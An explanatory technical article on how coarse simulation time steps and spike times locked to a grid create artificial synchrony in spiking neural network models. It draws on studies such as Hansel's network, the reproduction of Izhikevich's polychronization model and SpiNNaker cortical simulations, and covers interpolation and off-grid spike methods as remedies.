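In a connected network, neurons keep or lose synchrony by slightly shifting each other's spikes. Near the threshold, the voltage of the 575 pA neuron rises by 0.3 mV per millisecond, so an extra 0.03 mV makes it fire about 0.1 ms earlier. Connections in NEST's example network have effects of about this size. The strongest, 5 pA, raises the receiving neuron's voltage by less than 0.09 mV.

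A coarse time grid distorts small shifts in spike timing. Suppose an incoming spike advances a neuron's threshold crossing by 0.1 ms. If the neuron's period is 20.37 ms, the crossing moves to 20.27 ms and the program still records it at 21 ms, so the input has no effect on that spike. If the period is 21.03 ms, the crossing moves to 20.93 ms and the recorded spike moves from 22 to 21 ms, so the effect is ten times too large. The shifts may average to about the right size over many neurons with different timing, but a network of identical neurons with constant input has much less variety to average over.

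A grid-bound program can also merge identical neurons. Suppose two neurons in the NEST network cross the threshold 0.02 ms apart. In the exact solution, one fires before the other, and the gap between them may grow or shrink over the following cycles. If both crossings fall within one time step, however, the program resets both voltages to zero at the same grid point. Every neuron in this network receives input from all 128 neurons, itself included, with the same strength and delay, so the synaptic current is the same in all of them. Because the two neurons now have the same voltage and receive the same current, the program will give them identical spike times for the rest of the run. Other neurons can join a group formed this way, but the group can never split.

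*On Dynamics of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks with Conductance Based Synapses* (Cessac and Viéville, 2008) describes how the reset gives the same value to all starting voltages that have reached the threshold by then, after which they evolve identically. A longer time step widens the range of starting voltages that the reset merges.

In the NEST example, the 128 neurons begin evenly spread over the first half of the firing cycle (about 10.2 ms), so without coupling one reaches the threshold every 0.08 ms. On a 1 ms grid, the first spikes would leave the neurons in about 11 groups of 12, and on a 0.25 ms grid in about 41 groups of three. At NEST's step of 0.03125 ms (2⁻⁵ ms), neighbouring neurons are two or three steps apart, and they merge only if the coupling first brings them closer together.

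Merging barely changes *S* at first. The 128 uncoupled neurons have an *S* of about 0.24, and moving each of them by less than a millisecond hardly alters the average voltage. Merging has a larger effect later, because it keeps a group together when the coupling should spread it out again over several milliseconds. Each neuron that joins the group strengthens the group's combined input to the network.

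### The Hansel network

Hansel and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 1998. They simulated a small network of integrate-and-fire neurons in which every neuron excites every other, and found that the standard Euler and second-order Runge–Kutta methods needed very small time steps to reproduce the network's synchronization correctly. According to NEST, they showed that a finer time step or interpolated spike times reduced the artificial synchrony, so the error was too much synchrony.

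In their explanation, as Cessac and Viéville summarize it, the late reset described in the previous section first leaves the firing neuron with the wrong voltage. The synapses then carry this error to other neurons, shifting their spike times too. The error is therefore worse in a network than in a single neuron, because 128 neurons pass each other errors that all end on the same grid points.

Morrison and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2007 with exact integration between spikes, which ruled out the possibility that Euler's method or Runge–Kutta, rather than the grid, caused the trouble. They simulated the network from the NEST example for 10 seconds at each of a range of connection strengths. They ignored the first 5 seconds to let the network settle, then calculated *S* from voltages sampled every millisecond.

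The experiment compared a grid-bound program with two that calculated off-grid spikes:

| Simulation | Time step | Result for *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid spikes, used as the reference | about 0.001 ms | taken as correct |
| Off-grid spikes | 0.25 ms | accurate |
| Grid-bound spikes | about 0.031 ms | considerable error |

The grid-bound program did worse than the second simulation even though its step was eight times shorter. Its 0.031 ms step is also shorter than the 0.1 ms that many simulations of the cortex use, and far shorter than the roughly 12.5 ms between a neuron's spikes in this network. Judging by either comparison, a modeller would have expected the step to be more than fine enough.

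The error disappeared as the network approached the asynchronous state. This is consistent with the merging described above, although Morrison and colleagues do not test for merging. When 128 neurons spread their spikes over a whole 12.5 ms cycle, the spikes are about 0.1 ms apart, which is more than three time steps, so few share a step. In a partly synchronous network, many more threshold crossings fall close together.

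Morrison and colleagues measured the error in *S* as the root mean square of its relative deviation from the reference across connection strengths, which gives the size of the error but not its direction. They plotted this against the spike-time error of a single neuron that received about as much input as a neuron in the network, some 10,000 spikes per second. To get *S* right to about 1%, the error in the single neuron's spike times had to be 0.01 ms or less. Rounding spikes up to the grid delays them by *h*/2 on average, which would reach 0.01 ms at a step of about 0.02 ms.

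Morrison and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a simulation should resolve spike times ten times more finely than the phenomenon of interest. For synchrony on a scale of 1 ms, that would be 0.1 ms, but their own network required 0.01 ms. They acknowledge that errors in single neurons may have to be exceedingly small for a simulation to capture synchronization.

When a grid-bound and an off-grid simulation had the same error in a single neuron, the grid-bound one still had the larger error in *S*, so the error in *S* does not depend only on the average size of the timing errors. This is probably because rounding moves the spikes of different neurons to the same instants, whereas the small errors of interpolation should not line up across neurons. Rounding two spikes to the same grid point removes the interval between them, which would be preserved if both spikes were simply 0.01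 ms late.

NEST now provides the experiment as a program that users can run and change. It varies the connection strength from 0 to 5 pA in increments of 0.2 pA and calculates *S* for both types of neuron. Both types use a step of 0.031 ms here, so the only difference is whether spikes have to lie on the grid. To repeat the harder comparison, a user can give the off-grid neurons a step of 0.25 ms.

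The Hansel network is close to a worst case. Its neurons are identical and receive constant input, every neuron connects to every other with the same delay, and there is no noise, so nothing breaks up a false coincidence once it has formed. Cessac and Viéville object to extending Hansel's conclusions to arbitrary networks for this reason. They add that a network can amplify or damp the error from a time step, depending on the strengths of its synapses. The experiment shows that a step of 0.03 ms can be too coarse for some networks, but gives no estimate of how many.

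### Periodic orbits

Cessac and Viéville analysed a model that keeps the voltage continuous but lets spikes take effect only at multiples of a fixed interval, which can be as small as one likes. The network can have any size and any pattern of connections, but it must be deterministic and its external input must be constant. They prove that, for all but exceptional values of the synaptic strengths, the network's long-term behaviour consists of a finite number of stable periodic orbits. A periodic orbit is a pattern of activity that repeats exactly, and it is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

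The leak and the reset roughly explain why. Suppose two copies of a network started from different voltages but have produced the same spikes for some time. Between spikes, the leak shrinks the voltage difference between a neuron's two copies, and when the neuron fires, the reset erases it. With a time constant of 10 ms, the leak reduces a difference of 20 mV to 0.02 mV in 69 ms.

Now suppose that no neuron's voltage ever comes within 0.02 mV of the threshold at the instants when the program tests it. A gap smaller than that cannot change whether any neuron fires. So the next set of spikes depends only on the spikes of the last 69 ms, or 69 steps of 1 ms (a little longer if synaptic currents outlast the leak). For 128 neurons there are

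$$2^{128 \times 69}$$

possible patterns of that length. This is an enormous number, with more than 2,600 digits, but it is finite. A deterministic network must sooner or later come back to a pattern it has already produced, and from then on it repeats.

The argument fails if voltages can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, since a tiny difference in voltage could then determine whether a neuron fires. Cessac and Viéville define a quantity that measures how close the voltages come to the threshold. When it is positive, the network is periodic, and as it approaches zero, the periods can grow without limit. They call the region where it is zero the edge of chaos.

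In the exact solution for the first of the two pairs above, the ratio of the two periods is irrational, so the joint pattern of spikes never repeats exactly. On a 1 ms grid it repeats every 21 ms. On a 0.1 ms grid the periods are 210 and 204 steps, and the pattern repeats every 714 ms. On a 0.01 ms grid they are 2,098 and 2,037 steps, and the pattern repeats every 42.7 seconds. Cessac states that networks in general show the same tendency. As the grid interval shrinks, their activity takes longer to repeat, and in some regions the repeat time exceeds any time a computer could simulate.

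Cessac calls the effect an artificial synchronization, caused by aligning the spikes of distinct neurons on one grid, and credits *How precise is the timing of action potentials?* with raising the issue. The word has a broader meaning here than in the Hansel experiment. Neurons in a periodic orbit have fixed relative timing, but they needn't fire together. If their spikes are evenly staggered, the network is periodic but *S* is close to zero. Cessac's result therefore shows that a grid removes the endless drift that exact solutions can have, but it does not predict that *S* will rise, or by how much. If the period is longer than the simulation, no one can tell from the spikes that the network is periodic.

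### Why noise removes the effect

Cessac reports that noise removes this synchronization if it acts both on the voltage and on the value to which a neuron resets. In his 2011 model, each neuron resets to its own random value, drawn with a small variance. Two neurons that fire in the same time step therefore restart from different voltages, so their later spikes can occur at different times.

Noise also corrects much of the error in the uncoupled pairs. If each neuron's firing interval varies randomly by rather more than a step, its threshold crossings are about equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, and rounding delays each spike by half a step on average. On a 1 ms grid, the mean periods of the first pair become about 21.47 and 20.87 ms, instead of both being 21 ms. Both are half a millisecond too long, so the neurons fire slightly too slowly. But the periods again differ by 0.60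 ms, so the neurons no longer lock together, and the pair slips a cycle in about 0.74 s on average, close to the correct 0.71 s.

The noise can be weak. When the voltage rises at 0.3 mV per millisecond near the threshold, random fluctuations of about 0.3 mV shift a spike by a whole 1 ms step, and fluctuations of about 0.03 mV shift it by a whole 0.1 ms step. But the noise has to differ between neurons, because two identical neurons that have merged stay merged if they then receive exactly the same random input.

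Synchrony that comes from a model's equations can survive noise. In the excitatory network of *Stability of synchronization under stochastic perturbations*, the neurons still synchronized within a short time and with high probability when the model included random fluctuations. Adding a little noise to see whether a suspicious rhythm persists changes the model, however, and can also break up weak synchrony that was real. As a cleaner test, Morrison and colleagues suggest replacing the grid-bound neurons with off-grid ones and leaving the rest of the simulation unchanged.

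## Published brain simulations tested at different time steps

How much a coarse time step matters depends on the model and on what its author concluded from it. In one well-known network of 1,000 neurons, most of the main result disappeared when other researchers reduced the step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms. In a cortical model of about 77,000 neurons, rounding spike times to a 0.1 ms grid changed the firing statistics no more than using different random numbers did.

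### The polychronization network

In 2006 Eugene Izhikevich published a simulation of a small network in which groups of neurons fire in a reproducible sequence instead of all at once, which he called polychronization. Suppose a spike takes 8 ms to travel from neuron A to neuron C, and 3 ms from B to C. If A fires 5 ms before B, the two spikes reach C together and can make it fire. C's spike may then reach another neuron at the same time as other spikes and help make it fire, so that one starting pattern sets off a long chain. Izhikevich linked such groups to attention and consciousness.

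The network has 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, and each connects to 100 others. Each excitatory neuron has five connections at each whole-millisecond delay from 1 to 20 ms. Every millisecond, the program makes one randomly chosen neuron fire. The excitatory connections change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a learning rule that strengthens a connection when its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it when the spike arrives shortly after. After five hours of simulated time, the network had a gamma rhythm, and Izhikevich reported 5,000 to 6,000 polychronous groups.

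Robin Pauli and colleagues repeated this work in *Reproducing Polychronization*. Although they had Izhikevich's program, their first version in NEST produced only five groups in ten runs. One of the main differences was that Izhikevich's program applied incoming spikes at the beginning of a step and NEST applied them at the end, which alone shifted every delivery by 1 ms with a 1 ms step. Later versions produced the same spikes as the original for hours of simulated time and then diverged completely, because the two programs did the same arithmetic in a different order. Eventually they got a version that matched the original for the full five hours, which let them start changing one thing at a time.

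### A voltage of 1,000 mV

Izhikevich's neuron has two variables, the voltage *v* in millivolts and a recovery variable *u* that holds the neuron back after it has fired:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a\,(0.2v - u)$$

*I* is the input, and *a* sets how quickly *u* changes. The squared term produces the spike by making the voltage climb faster and faster once it is high enough. The program then resets the voltage.

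The original program uses Euler's method, with two half-steps of 0.5 ms for *v* and one full step of 1 ms for *u*. This works badly during a spike. If *v* is 20 mV at the start of a step, and *u* and *I* are left out for simplicity, the first half-step gives

$$20 + 0.5\,(16 + 100 + 140) = 148 \text{ mV}$$

and the second takes the voltage from 148 to about 1,026 mV. Pauli and colleagues frequently saw values of around 1,000 mV in the simulation, when a real neuron's voltage peaks at a few tens of millivolts.

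The reset removes the excess from *v*, but the program has already used the inflated voltage to update *u*, which affects when the neuron fires next. The size of the overshoot depends on the voltage at the start of the last step, so it differs from spike to spike. With a constant input of 4 pA, the neuron should settle into firing at equal intervals. In the original program, the intervals averaged 146 ms with a standard deviation of about 18 ms. More accurate integration reduced the standard deviation to about half a millisecond.

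### Three versions of the network

To find out which results depended on the step, Pauli and colleagues compared three versions:

- The original version calculates the neurons in 1 ms steps, as Izhikevich did.
- The locked version calculates them in ten substeps of 0.1 ms, but a neuron that crosses the threshold still has to wait until the end of the millisecond to emit its spike and reset.
- The high-resolution version uses a 0.1 ms step for everything, so spikes and resets can occur at any tenth of a millisecond.

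The locked version has the same connection strengths and delays as the original, but the high-resolution version could not keep them all. In Izhikevich's program, an incoming spike acts as a current lasting one time step, so a step ten times shorter would have made every spike much weaker. To compensate, Pauli and colleagues raised the maximum connection strength from 10 to 85 in the program's units and scaled the learning rule to match. They checked that one spike of maximum strength still had the same effect on the receiving neuron's voltage, and that two arriving together still made it fire. They also drew the delays between excitatory neurons at random from 1 to 20 ms in steps of 0.1 ms, to remove coincidences caused by whole-millisecond delays.

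All three versions kept the original stimulus of one forced spike per millisecond. The results were as follows:

| | Original | Locked | High resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per neuron per second | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Irregularity of the intervals between spikes | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Strongest rhythm | about 40 Hz | about 27 Hz | about 25 Hz |
| Fano factor, 1 ms bins | 2.21 | 2.29 | 1.89 |
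| Fano factor, 0.5 ms bins | 12.20 | 12.34 | 2.91 |
| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

Irregularity here is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. The Fano factor is the variance of the number of spikes per time bin divided by the mean number. It is about 1 if neurons fire independently and higher if they tend to fire together.

Modellers often check the statistics in the first two rows, firing rates and irregularity. A researcher who compared only these between the locked and high-resolution versions would have missed the difference in the last row and concluded that a 1 ms grid was harmless.

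### Integration error and grid error

The gamma rhythm disappeared in the locked version, which differed from the original only in the accuracy of its integration. Moving spikes off the 1 ms grid made little further difference, from 27 to 25 Hz. The 40 Hz rhythm was therefore an artifact of the crude integration, not of locking spikes to the grid. The 128-neuron network in the previous section had a different error, which persisted even with exact integration.

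Better integration tripled the number of groups, probably because the irregular timing of the original neurons had broken up many chains. Moving spikes and delays to the finer grid then cut the number by a factor of about 86. The two errors in the original had partly cancelled each other, but its count of 4,300 was still about 28 times that of the high-resolution version. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs. The interquartile range was about 1,100 groups in the locked version and 25 in the high-resolution one.

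A small loss of coincidences can have such a large effect because of how the analysis program defines a group. The program triggers three neurons so that their spikes reach a common target together, then follows the resulting activity. It counts the activity as a group only if the longest chain is at least seven layers deep. If a finer grid halved a chain's chance of continuing at each of seven layers, only one chain in 128 would survive, which is a larger drop than the one observed. The count is also sensitive to the cutoff. In one run of the original network, requiring five layers instead of seven increased the number of groups from 4,305 to 27,116, and requiring ten reduced it to 608. Pauli and colleagues found no scientific justification for the choice of seven.

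They attribute most of the reported groups to artificial synchrony from the low resolution. This is a reasonable judgement of the published result, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of rounding spike times, because the delays changed too, and whole-millisecond delays cause coincidences even in an exact solution. A fourth version, with a 0.1 ms step and the old whole-millisecond delays, would show how much of the drop came from the spike times alone.

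The Fano factor in 0.5 ms bins also needs care. If all spikes fall on a 1 ms grid, every second half-millisecond bin is empty, so the counts vary more even if the neurons have nothing to do with each other. If *F* is the Fano factor in 1 ms bins and *μ* the mean number of spikes in the network per millisecond, the value in 0.5 ms bins should be

$$F_{0.5} = F + \frac{\mu}{2}$$

At the firing rate in the table, *μ* is about 3.3 for the original network, which gives a factor of about 3.9. The published 12.20 is much higher, and it is not clear why. The jump shows that the spikes lie on a grid, but its size is a poor measure of how much extra synchrony the network had. With 1 ms bins, which give a fairer comparison, the locked version exceeds the high-resolution one by about a fifth.

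### Other choices that changed the result

The number of groups also depended on details other than the time step. It fell by around 90% when Pauli and colleagues replaced the forced spike every millisecond with independent random input to each neuron. When they changed the learning rule to use all pairs of spikes instead of only the nearest ones, no run had more than 11 groups. Limiting the delays to 5 ms raised the median to 35,000.

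The random numbers also affected the network's rhythm. Over 100 runs of the version that reproduced Izhikevich's program exactly, the network settled into a rhythm of about 60 Hz in 87 runs and about 40 Hz in the other 13. Another version used the same neuron equations and step, but its own random numbers and standard arithmetic in the synapses. It settled at about 60 Hz in 14% of runs and about 40 Hz in 86%. The network figures in the table come from the slower state. Anyone who ran the model once at each of two time steps could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of the step. A set of ten runs has about a one in four chance of missing a state that occurs 13% of the time.

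The polychronization network is strong evidence that a 1 ms step can produce a false conclusion in a published model. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because this model would probably have given unstable results with any step. Pauli and colleagues say they chose it to illustrate reproducibility problems, and that almost any study with published code would have served the same purpose.

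### Plasticity and the order of spikes

A network that learns can turn a timing error into a lasting change in its connections. Brette and colleagues give an example in which three spikes reach a neuron within one time step. In the exact solution, the second spike makes the neuron fire. The first two connections grow stronger, and the third grows weaker because its spike arrived after the neuron fired. A program that restricts spikes to a time grid applies all three at the end of the step, treats them all as having made the neuron fire, and strengthens all three connections.

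In the learning rule they used, a well-timed spike strengthens a connection by up to 0.5% of its maximum, and a late one weakens it by up to 0.525%. Treating a well-timed spike as late, or the reverse, can therefore change the connection's strength by about 1% of the maximum. About a hundred such errors in the same direction would take a connection from zero to full strength.

Brette and colleagues tested the effect of the time step on one integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,000 plastic connections, each carrying an average of 5 random spikes per second. They simulated 1,000 seconds with the same input in every run. The neuron fired about 10% more often in a clock-driven simulation with a 0.1 ms step than in an event-driven simulation. The difference almost disappeared only when they shortened the step to 0.001 ms. The final strengths of the connections also differed, and some connections grew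 stronger at one timing precision and weaker at another.

The input was dense enough to make ambiguous steps common. With 5,000 spikes arriving per second, a 0.1 ms step contains an average of half a spike, and about 900 steps per second contain two or more. At 0.001 ms, only about 12 steps per second do, even though there are a hundred times as many steps. Most ambiguous steps do no harm, because the order of the spikes matters only if the neuron fires during the step. But the errors tend to strengthen connections, and a stronger connection makes the neuron fire more often, which creates more chances for the same error.

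Without plasticity, the same review found much milder effects. A single neuron with fixed connections fired at slightly different times with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms, and under strong input it sometimes gained or lost a spike, but its firing statistics over long periods stayed the same. Brette and colleagues also connected 225 neurons so that each excited all the others after 0.2 ms, and drove each one with random input. Occasionally all or most of the neurons fired together. Depending on the step, these events came late, did not happen, or appeared when the event-driven simulation had none.

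The connections in that network were weak, and most of each neuron's input came from outside. But the random input held the average neuron at roughly half its threshold, and about 60 spikes from other neurons, arriving together, would make it fire. Near such a tipping point, a few mistimed spikes can determine whether the whole network fires. The average firing rate would hardly change, because a late network-wide event still contributes the same number of spikes.

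Rudolph and Destexhe (2007), in *How much can we trust neural simulation strategies?*, also found drastic differences between clock-driven and event-driven simulations of models with STDP. They conclude that researchers should judge a simulator by its exactness as well as its speed, even if greater exactness makes it slower. Both also co-wrote the review by Brette and colleagues, so the two publications are not independent evidence. The 10% figure comes from one neuron with one learning rule and one pattern of input, so it can't be used to estimate the error in a brain simulation. It does show that the common step of 0.1 ms can be too coarse for a model that learns, even when the modeller cares only about the average firing rate.

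### A cortical model whose statistics survive

A much larger test had a reassuring result. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, ran Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. The model has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers and about 300 million connections of fixed strength.

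van Albada and colleagues simulated the model in three ways, all with a 0.1 ms step. One was ordinary NEST, with spikes on the grid. The second was NEST with off-grid spikes, which served as the reference. The third was SpiNNaker, a computer with many small processors built specially for spiking networks. SpiNNaker uses numbers of limited precision and a slightly less accurate formula for the voltage, so this comparison tested more than the grid.

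Each simulation covered 10 seconds, and they discarded the first second. For each of the model's eight populations, they compared how firing rates were distributed across neurons, how irregular the intervals between spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. Each simulation used different random numbers, which made some difference inevitable, so they also ran the off-grid version three times with different random numbers to see how much the results varied when the method stayed the same. The differences between the methods were about as large as the differences between these runs.

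This measure suits large networks better than comparing individual spikes. Morrison and colleagues simulated a chaotic network of 12,800 neurons, but they measured the error in single neurons with similar input, whose spike times do converge as the time step shrinks. Comparing many runs of the full network is more direct because it includes the neurons' effects on one another.

Several features of the cortical model probably protect it. Its excitatory delays average 1.5 ms, with a standard deviation of 0.75 ms, so an average rounding error of 0.05 ms is small compared with their spread. Connection strengths also vary, and each neuron receives input from a different random selection of the others. Two neurons that happen to fire in the same step therefore soon receive different currents and stop firing together, unlike those in the 128-neuron network.

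Van Albada and colleagues ran the model once with random external input spikes and once with a constant current instead, and the three methods agreed closely both times. The agreement apparently didn't require external noise, as the varied connections seem to have produced enough irregularity by themselves.

The comparison could not have detected most changes in synchrony on a scale finer than 2 ms, because van Albada and colleagues calculated correlations from spike counts in 2 ms bins, twenty times the time step. Rounding a spike up to the next 0.1 ms moves it into another bin only about 2.5% of the time. They also did not run the full network with a 1 ms step. The network's synaptic currents decay with a time constant of 0.5 ms, so only about 14% of a current would remain by the end of such a step.

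They did test single neurons at a 1 ms step. Neurons in grid-bound NEST fired slightly late, as expected from rounding up, and those in SpiNNaker fired slightly early. When the neurons fired often, SpiNNaker was more accurate by every measure they used, even though it calculated the voltage less exactly. The two errors may partly cancel, as they did for Euler's method in the earlier table of single-neuron spike times. At a 0.1 ms step, both simulators followed the reference voltages closely.

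### Deciding which statistics must hold

One could argue from the cortical model that any time step is acceptable if the network still behaves as it should. Van Albada and colleagues make a similar argument about special-purpose hardware. They think a machine may sacrifice some precision for speed if it still produces the desired network behaviour, and that the main question is how to define that behaviour. This is a sensible standard for chaotic networks.

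A simulation can reproduce one statistic accurately and still get another wrong. The locked polychronization network had nearly correct firing rates and irregularity, but 86 times too many groups. For the neuron with 1,000 plastic connections, even the average rate was wrong, though the same step would have been adequate for a neuron that did not learn. A modeller therefore has to test the quantity the conclusion depends on and, if the model learns, test it after learning has finished. For claims about synchrony, the modeller has to measure coincidences at the scale the claim is about.

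A modeller can test the usual time step by running the network several times at that step and several times at a smaller one, keeping the delays and the effect of each spike the same. If the two sets of runs differ no more than runs within each set do, the usual step is probably fine for the quantity being measured. This test combines the approaches of Pauli and colleagues and van Albada and colleagues, and would also reveal a network with two states if there are enough runs to see both.

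### Step sizes in large simulations

A step of 0.1 ms is typical in neuroscience, according to van Albada and colleagues, partly because modellers want to avoid artificial synchronization. SpiNNaker's designers chose 1 ms so that the machine could run in real time, which is useful for controlling robots. To run the cortical model at 0.1 ms without losing spikes, van Albada and colleagues had to slow SpiNNaker to a twentieth of real-time speed.

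Most of that slowdown came from the number of connections. SpiNNaker's designers had assumed about 1,000 incoming connections per neuron, but the cortical model has closer to 10,000. The table below shows van Albada and colleagues' estimate of the work each processor does per millisecond of simulated time. The last row extends their estimate to a time step ten times smaller.

| Time step | Updating neurons | Processing spikes at connections | Total |
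|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20,000 cycles | 1,800,000 cycles | 1,820,000 cycles |
| 0.1 ms | 200,000 cycles | 1,800,000 cycles | 2,000,000 cycles |
| 0.01 ms | 2,000,000 cycles | 1,800,000 cycles | 3,800,000 cycles |

On these figures, shortening the time step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms adds only about 10% to the work, while shortening it again to 0.01 ms nearly doubles it. These are rough numbers for one machine, and they leave out overheads that in practice doubled the running time at 0.1 ms.

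The cortical model already contains about half of the connections its neurons would receive in a real brain, so a larger model would have only moderately more connections per neuron, and the balance between updates and spikes should stay similar. A 0.1 ms step may not be as accurate in a larger model, which could include regions that learn or that synchronize much more strongly than this patch of cortex. The step would have to be tested again for those regions.

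## Interpolated spike times and event-driven simulation

When a program restricts spikes to a time grid, halving the time step halves the spike-time errors at best and doubles the number of updates. Changing how the program handles spikes can reduce the errors far more. A clock-driven program can keep the same step but estimate when each neuron crossed the threshold within it. An event-driven program can calculate the time of each neuron's next spike directly, without using time steps.

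### Interpolating the threshold crossing

When a neuron fires during a step, the program has its voltage $V_0$ from before the crossing and $V_h$ from after it. The simplest estimate draws a straight line between the two and finds where it meets the threshold:

$$\delta = h\,\frac{V_{th} - V_0}{V_h - V_0}$$

The neuron with a constant current of 575 pA has a voltage of 19.887 mV at 20 ms and 20.184 mV at 21 ms. A straight line between these two points reaches the 20 mV threshold at 20.381 ms, and the true crossing is at 20.369 ms. Interpolation therefore reduces the error from 0.63 ms, for a spike recorded at 21 ms, to 0.012 ms, and it uses only two voltages that the program had already calculated.

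The remaining error arises because the voltage follows a curve and not a line. Morrison and colleagues derive its size from a Taylor series, which expresses the curve through its slope $\dot V$, its curvature $\ddot V$ and further terms. At the crossing, the line and the curve differ by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\ddot V|\,\delta\,(h-\delta) \le \tfrac{1}{8}\,|\ddot V|\,h^2$$

Dividing this voltage error by the slope turns it into a timing error of at most

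$$|\sigma| \le \frac{1}{8}\left|\frac{\ddot V}{\dot V}\right| h^2$$

For the example neuron, the ratio of curvature to slope is 1/10 per millisecond, so the error can't exceed 0.0125 ms with a 1 ms step.

Curved interpolation estimates spike times more accurately than linear interpolation. A polynomial of order *n* has *n* + 1 coefficients, so it can match *n* + 1 known facts about the voltage. A straight line matches the voltages at both ends of the step, a quadratic also matches the slope at the start, and a cubic matches the slopes at both ends. The neuron's differential equation supplies these slopes with almost no extra computation. Interpolation of order *n* gives an error of order $h^{n+1}$, because that is the first term the polynomial doesn't match. Rounding spike times to the grid corresponds to *n* = 0, with an error proportional to *h*.

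For the first spike of the example neuron, the errors are:

| Interpolation | Error with a 1 ms step | Error with a 0.1 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| None (spike at the next grid point) | 0.63 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Linear | 0.012 ms | 0.0001 ms |
| Quadratic | 0.00014 ms | 0.0000002 ms |
| Cubic | 0.000002 ms | 0.0000000002 ms |

The gains from the shorter step are not exact powers of ten because the crossing falls at a different point within the step.

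Dividing by a small slope can also magnify a voltage error. The example neuron's voltage rises by 0.3 mV per millisecond at the threshold; if it rose by only 0.003 mV per millisecond, the same error would shift the spike time a hundred times as much. Shelley and Tao exclude this case from their error analysis by assuming that the slope at the threshold is never close to zero. In a network with fluctuating input, some voltages will barely reach the threshold, and the program will time those spikes less accurately.

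### Correcting the reset

Estimating a spike's time more accurately doesn't make later spike times more accurate if the program still resets the voltage at the end of the step. Hansel and colleagues and, independently, Michael Shelley therefore added a second correction, which sets the voltage at the end of the step to what it would be if the reset had happened at the estimated spike time.

Shelley and Tao do this by looking for a fictitious voltage $\tilde V_0$ at the start of the step, from which the neuron would have passed through the reset value at the moment of the spike. With exact integration between spikes, the example neuron has to satisfy

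$$\tilde V_h = 0.905\,\tilde V_0 + 2.19, \qquad \tilde V_0 + \frac{\delta}{h}\,(\tilde V_h - \tilde V_0) = 0$$

The first equation advances the voltage by 1 ms, and the second makes the straight line between the two voltages pass through zero at the spike. The solution starts at −0.86 mV and ends at 1.41 mV, which is exactly the correct voltage at 21 ms. The spike time is 0.012 ms late, but the final voltage is still exact because the errors of the two straight lines cancel when the input is constant. The neuron therefore begins its next cycle correctly, and no lag builds up. If the input changes during the step, the errors cancel only partly.

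The accuracy of the whole simulation depends on its weakest part. Shelley and Tao find that the error shrinks with order

$$\min(m+1,\; p,\; q+1)$$

where *p* is the order of the integrator, *q* is the order of the interpolation, and *m* describes how smoothly a synapse's effect begins. The effect grows like $s^m$ at a short time *s* after a spike arrives. If it begins with a jump, *m* is 0. The synaptic current in the NEST example rises linearly at first, so *m* is 1, and even a fourth-order integrator would give only second-order accuracy. Shelley and Tao used *m* = 5 in their main test to keep this limit out of the way. When they lowered *m* to 2, 1 and 0, their fourth-order method dropped to third, second and first order.

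With smooth synapses, the fourth-order method reached eight correct digits at a step of 0.1 ms, while the corrected second-order method needed a step of about 0.001 ms. The corrections add little computation, and when synaptic conductances don't depend on voltage, the fourth-order method needs only two evaluations of the network input per step.

The smoothness limit comes from integrating across the moment when a synapse switches on. A program can avoid this limit by ending the integration step at that moment, but doing so requires the arrival time of each incoming spike.

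### Off-grid spikes

In the scheme of Morrison and colleagues, every spike carries two numbers, the grid point at the end of its time step and its offset from the start of the step. The receiving neuron sorts the spikes due within a step by their offsets and moves from one to the next with the exact formula. If two spikes arrive at offsets $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the updates are

$$y(t+\delta_1) = P(\delta_1)\,y(t) + x_1$$
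$$y(t+\delta_2) = P(\delta_2-\delta_1)\,y(t+\delta_1) + x_2$$
$$y(t+h) = P(h-\delta_2)\,y(t+\delta_2)$$

As before, *y* is the neuron's state, *P* advances that state in the absence of input, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the effects of the two spikes. After each update, the program checks whether the voltage has passed the threshold. If it has, the program interpolates to find the spike time, holds the voltage at reset for the refractory period, and calculates the rest of the step from there.

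The program can still process the neurons one at a time as long as every synaptic delay is at least one step long, because a spike emitted during a step then can't reach any neuron before the step ends. Morrison and colleagues call the method a hybrid because it is clock-driven for the network and event-driven for each neuron. *NEVESIM* describes the reverse combination, an event-driven simulator that can include clock-driven neurons by sending them regular ticks as events.

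If the equations between spikes are linear, the program doesn't need to sort the incoming spikes. It can calculate what each one contributes at the end of the step, $P(h-\delta)\,x$, and add the contributions in any order. This summing version is faster than the sorting version but tests the threshold only once per step, so it interpolates over longer intervals. In one test, where a neuron received 16 spikes per millisecond, the error of the sorting version stopped growing at coarse steps because the incoming spikes already divided each step into short intervals.

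A program that interpolates the times of outgoing spikes also needs exact times for incoming ones, because rounding them introduces errors into the voltages used for the interpolation. Suppose a spike that raises the voltage by 1 mV takes effect 0.5 ms late. Its contribution has had less time to decay, so the voltage afterwards is about 0.05 mV too high. If the voltage is rising at 0.3 mV per millisecond, the neuron's next spike comes about 0.17 ms early, an error that interpolation cannot correct.

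With precise times for incoming spikes and cubic interpolation for outgoing ones, the errors in a single neuron's spike times and voltage fell to about $10^{-14}$ ms and $10^{-14}$ mV at a step of 0.001 ms, and smaller steps did not reduce them further. These errors are close to the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. A double-precision number has about 16 significant digits, so a voltage near 20 mV is accurate to a few times $10^{-15}$ mV at best. At a typical slope of 1 mV/ms, the error in spike time, in milliseconds, is about the same size.

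A spike time stored as a single number, measured from the start of the simulation, becomes less precise as it grows. After 1,000 seconds, its resolution is only about $10^{-10}$ ms. Storing the step and the offset within it separately avoids this. Binary numbers also can't represent 0.1 ms exactly, so Morrison and colleagues recommend steps that are powers of two, such as 0.125 or 0.03125 ms.

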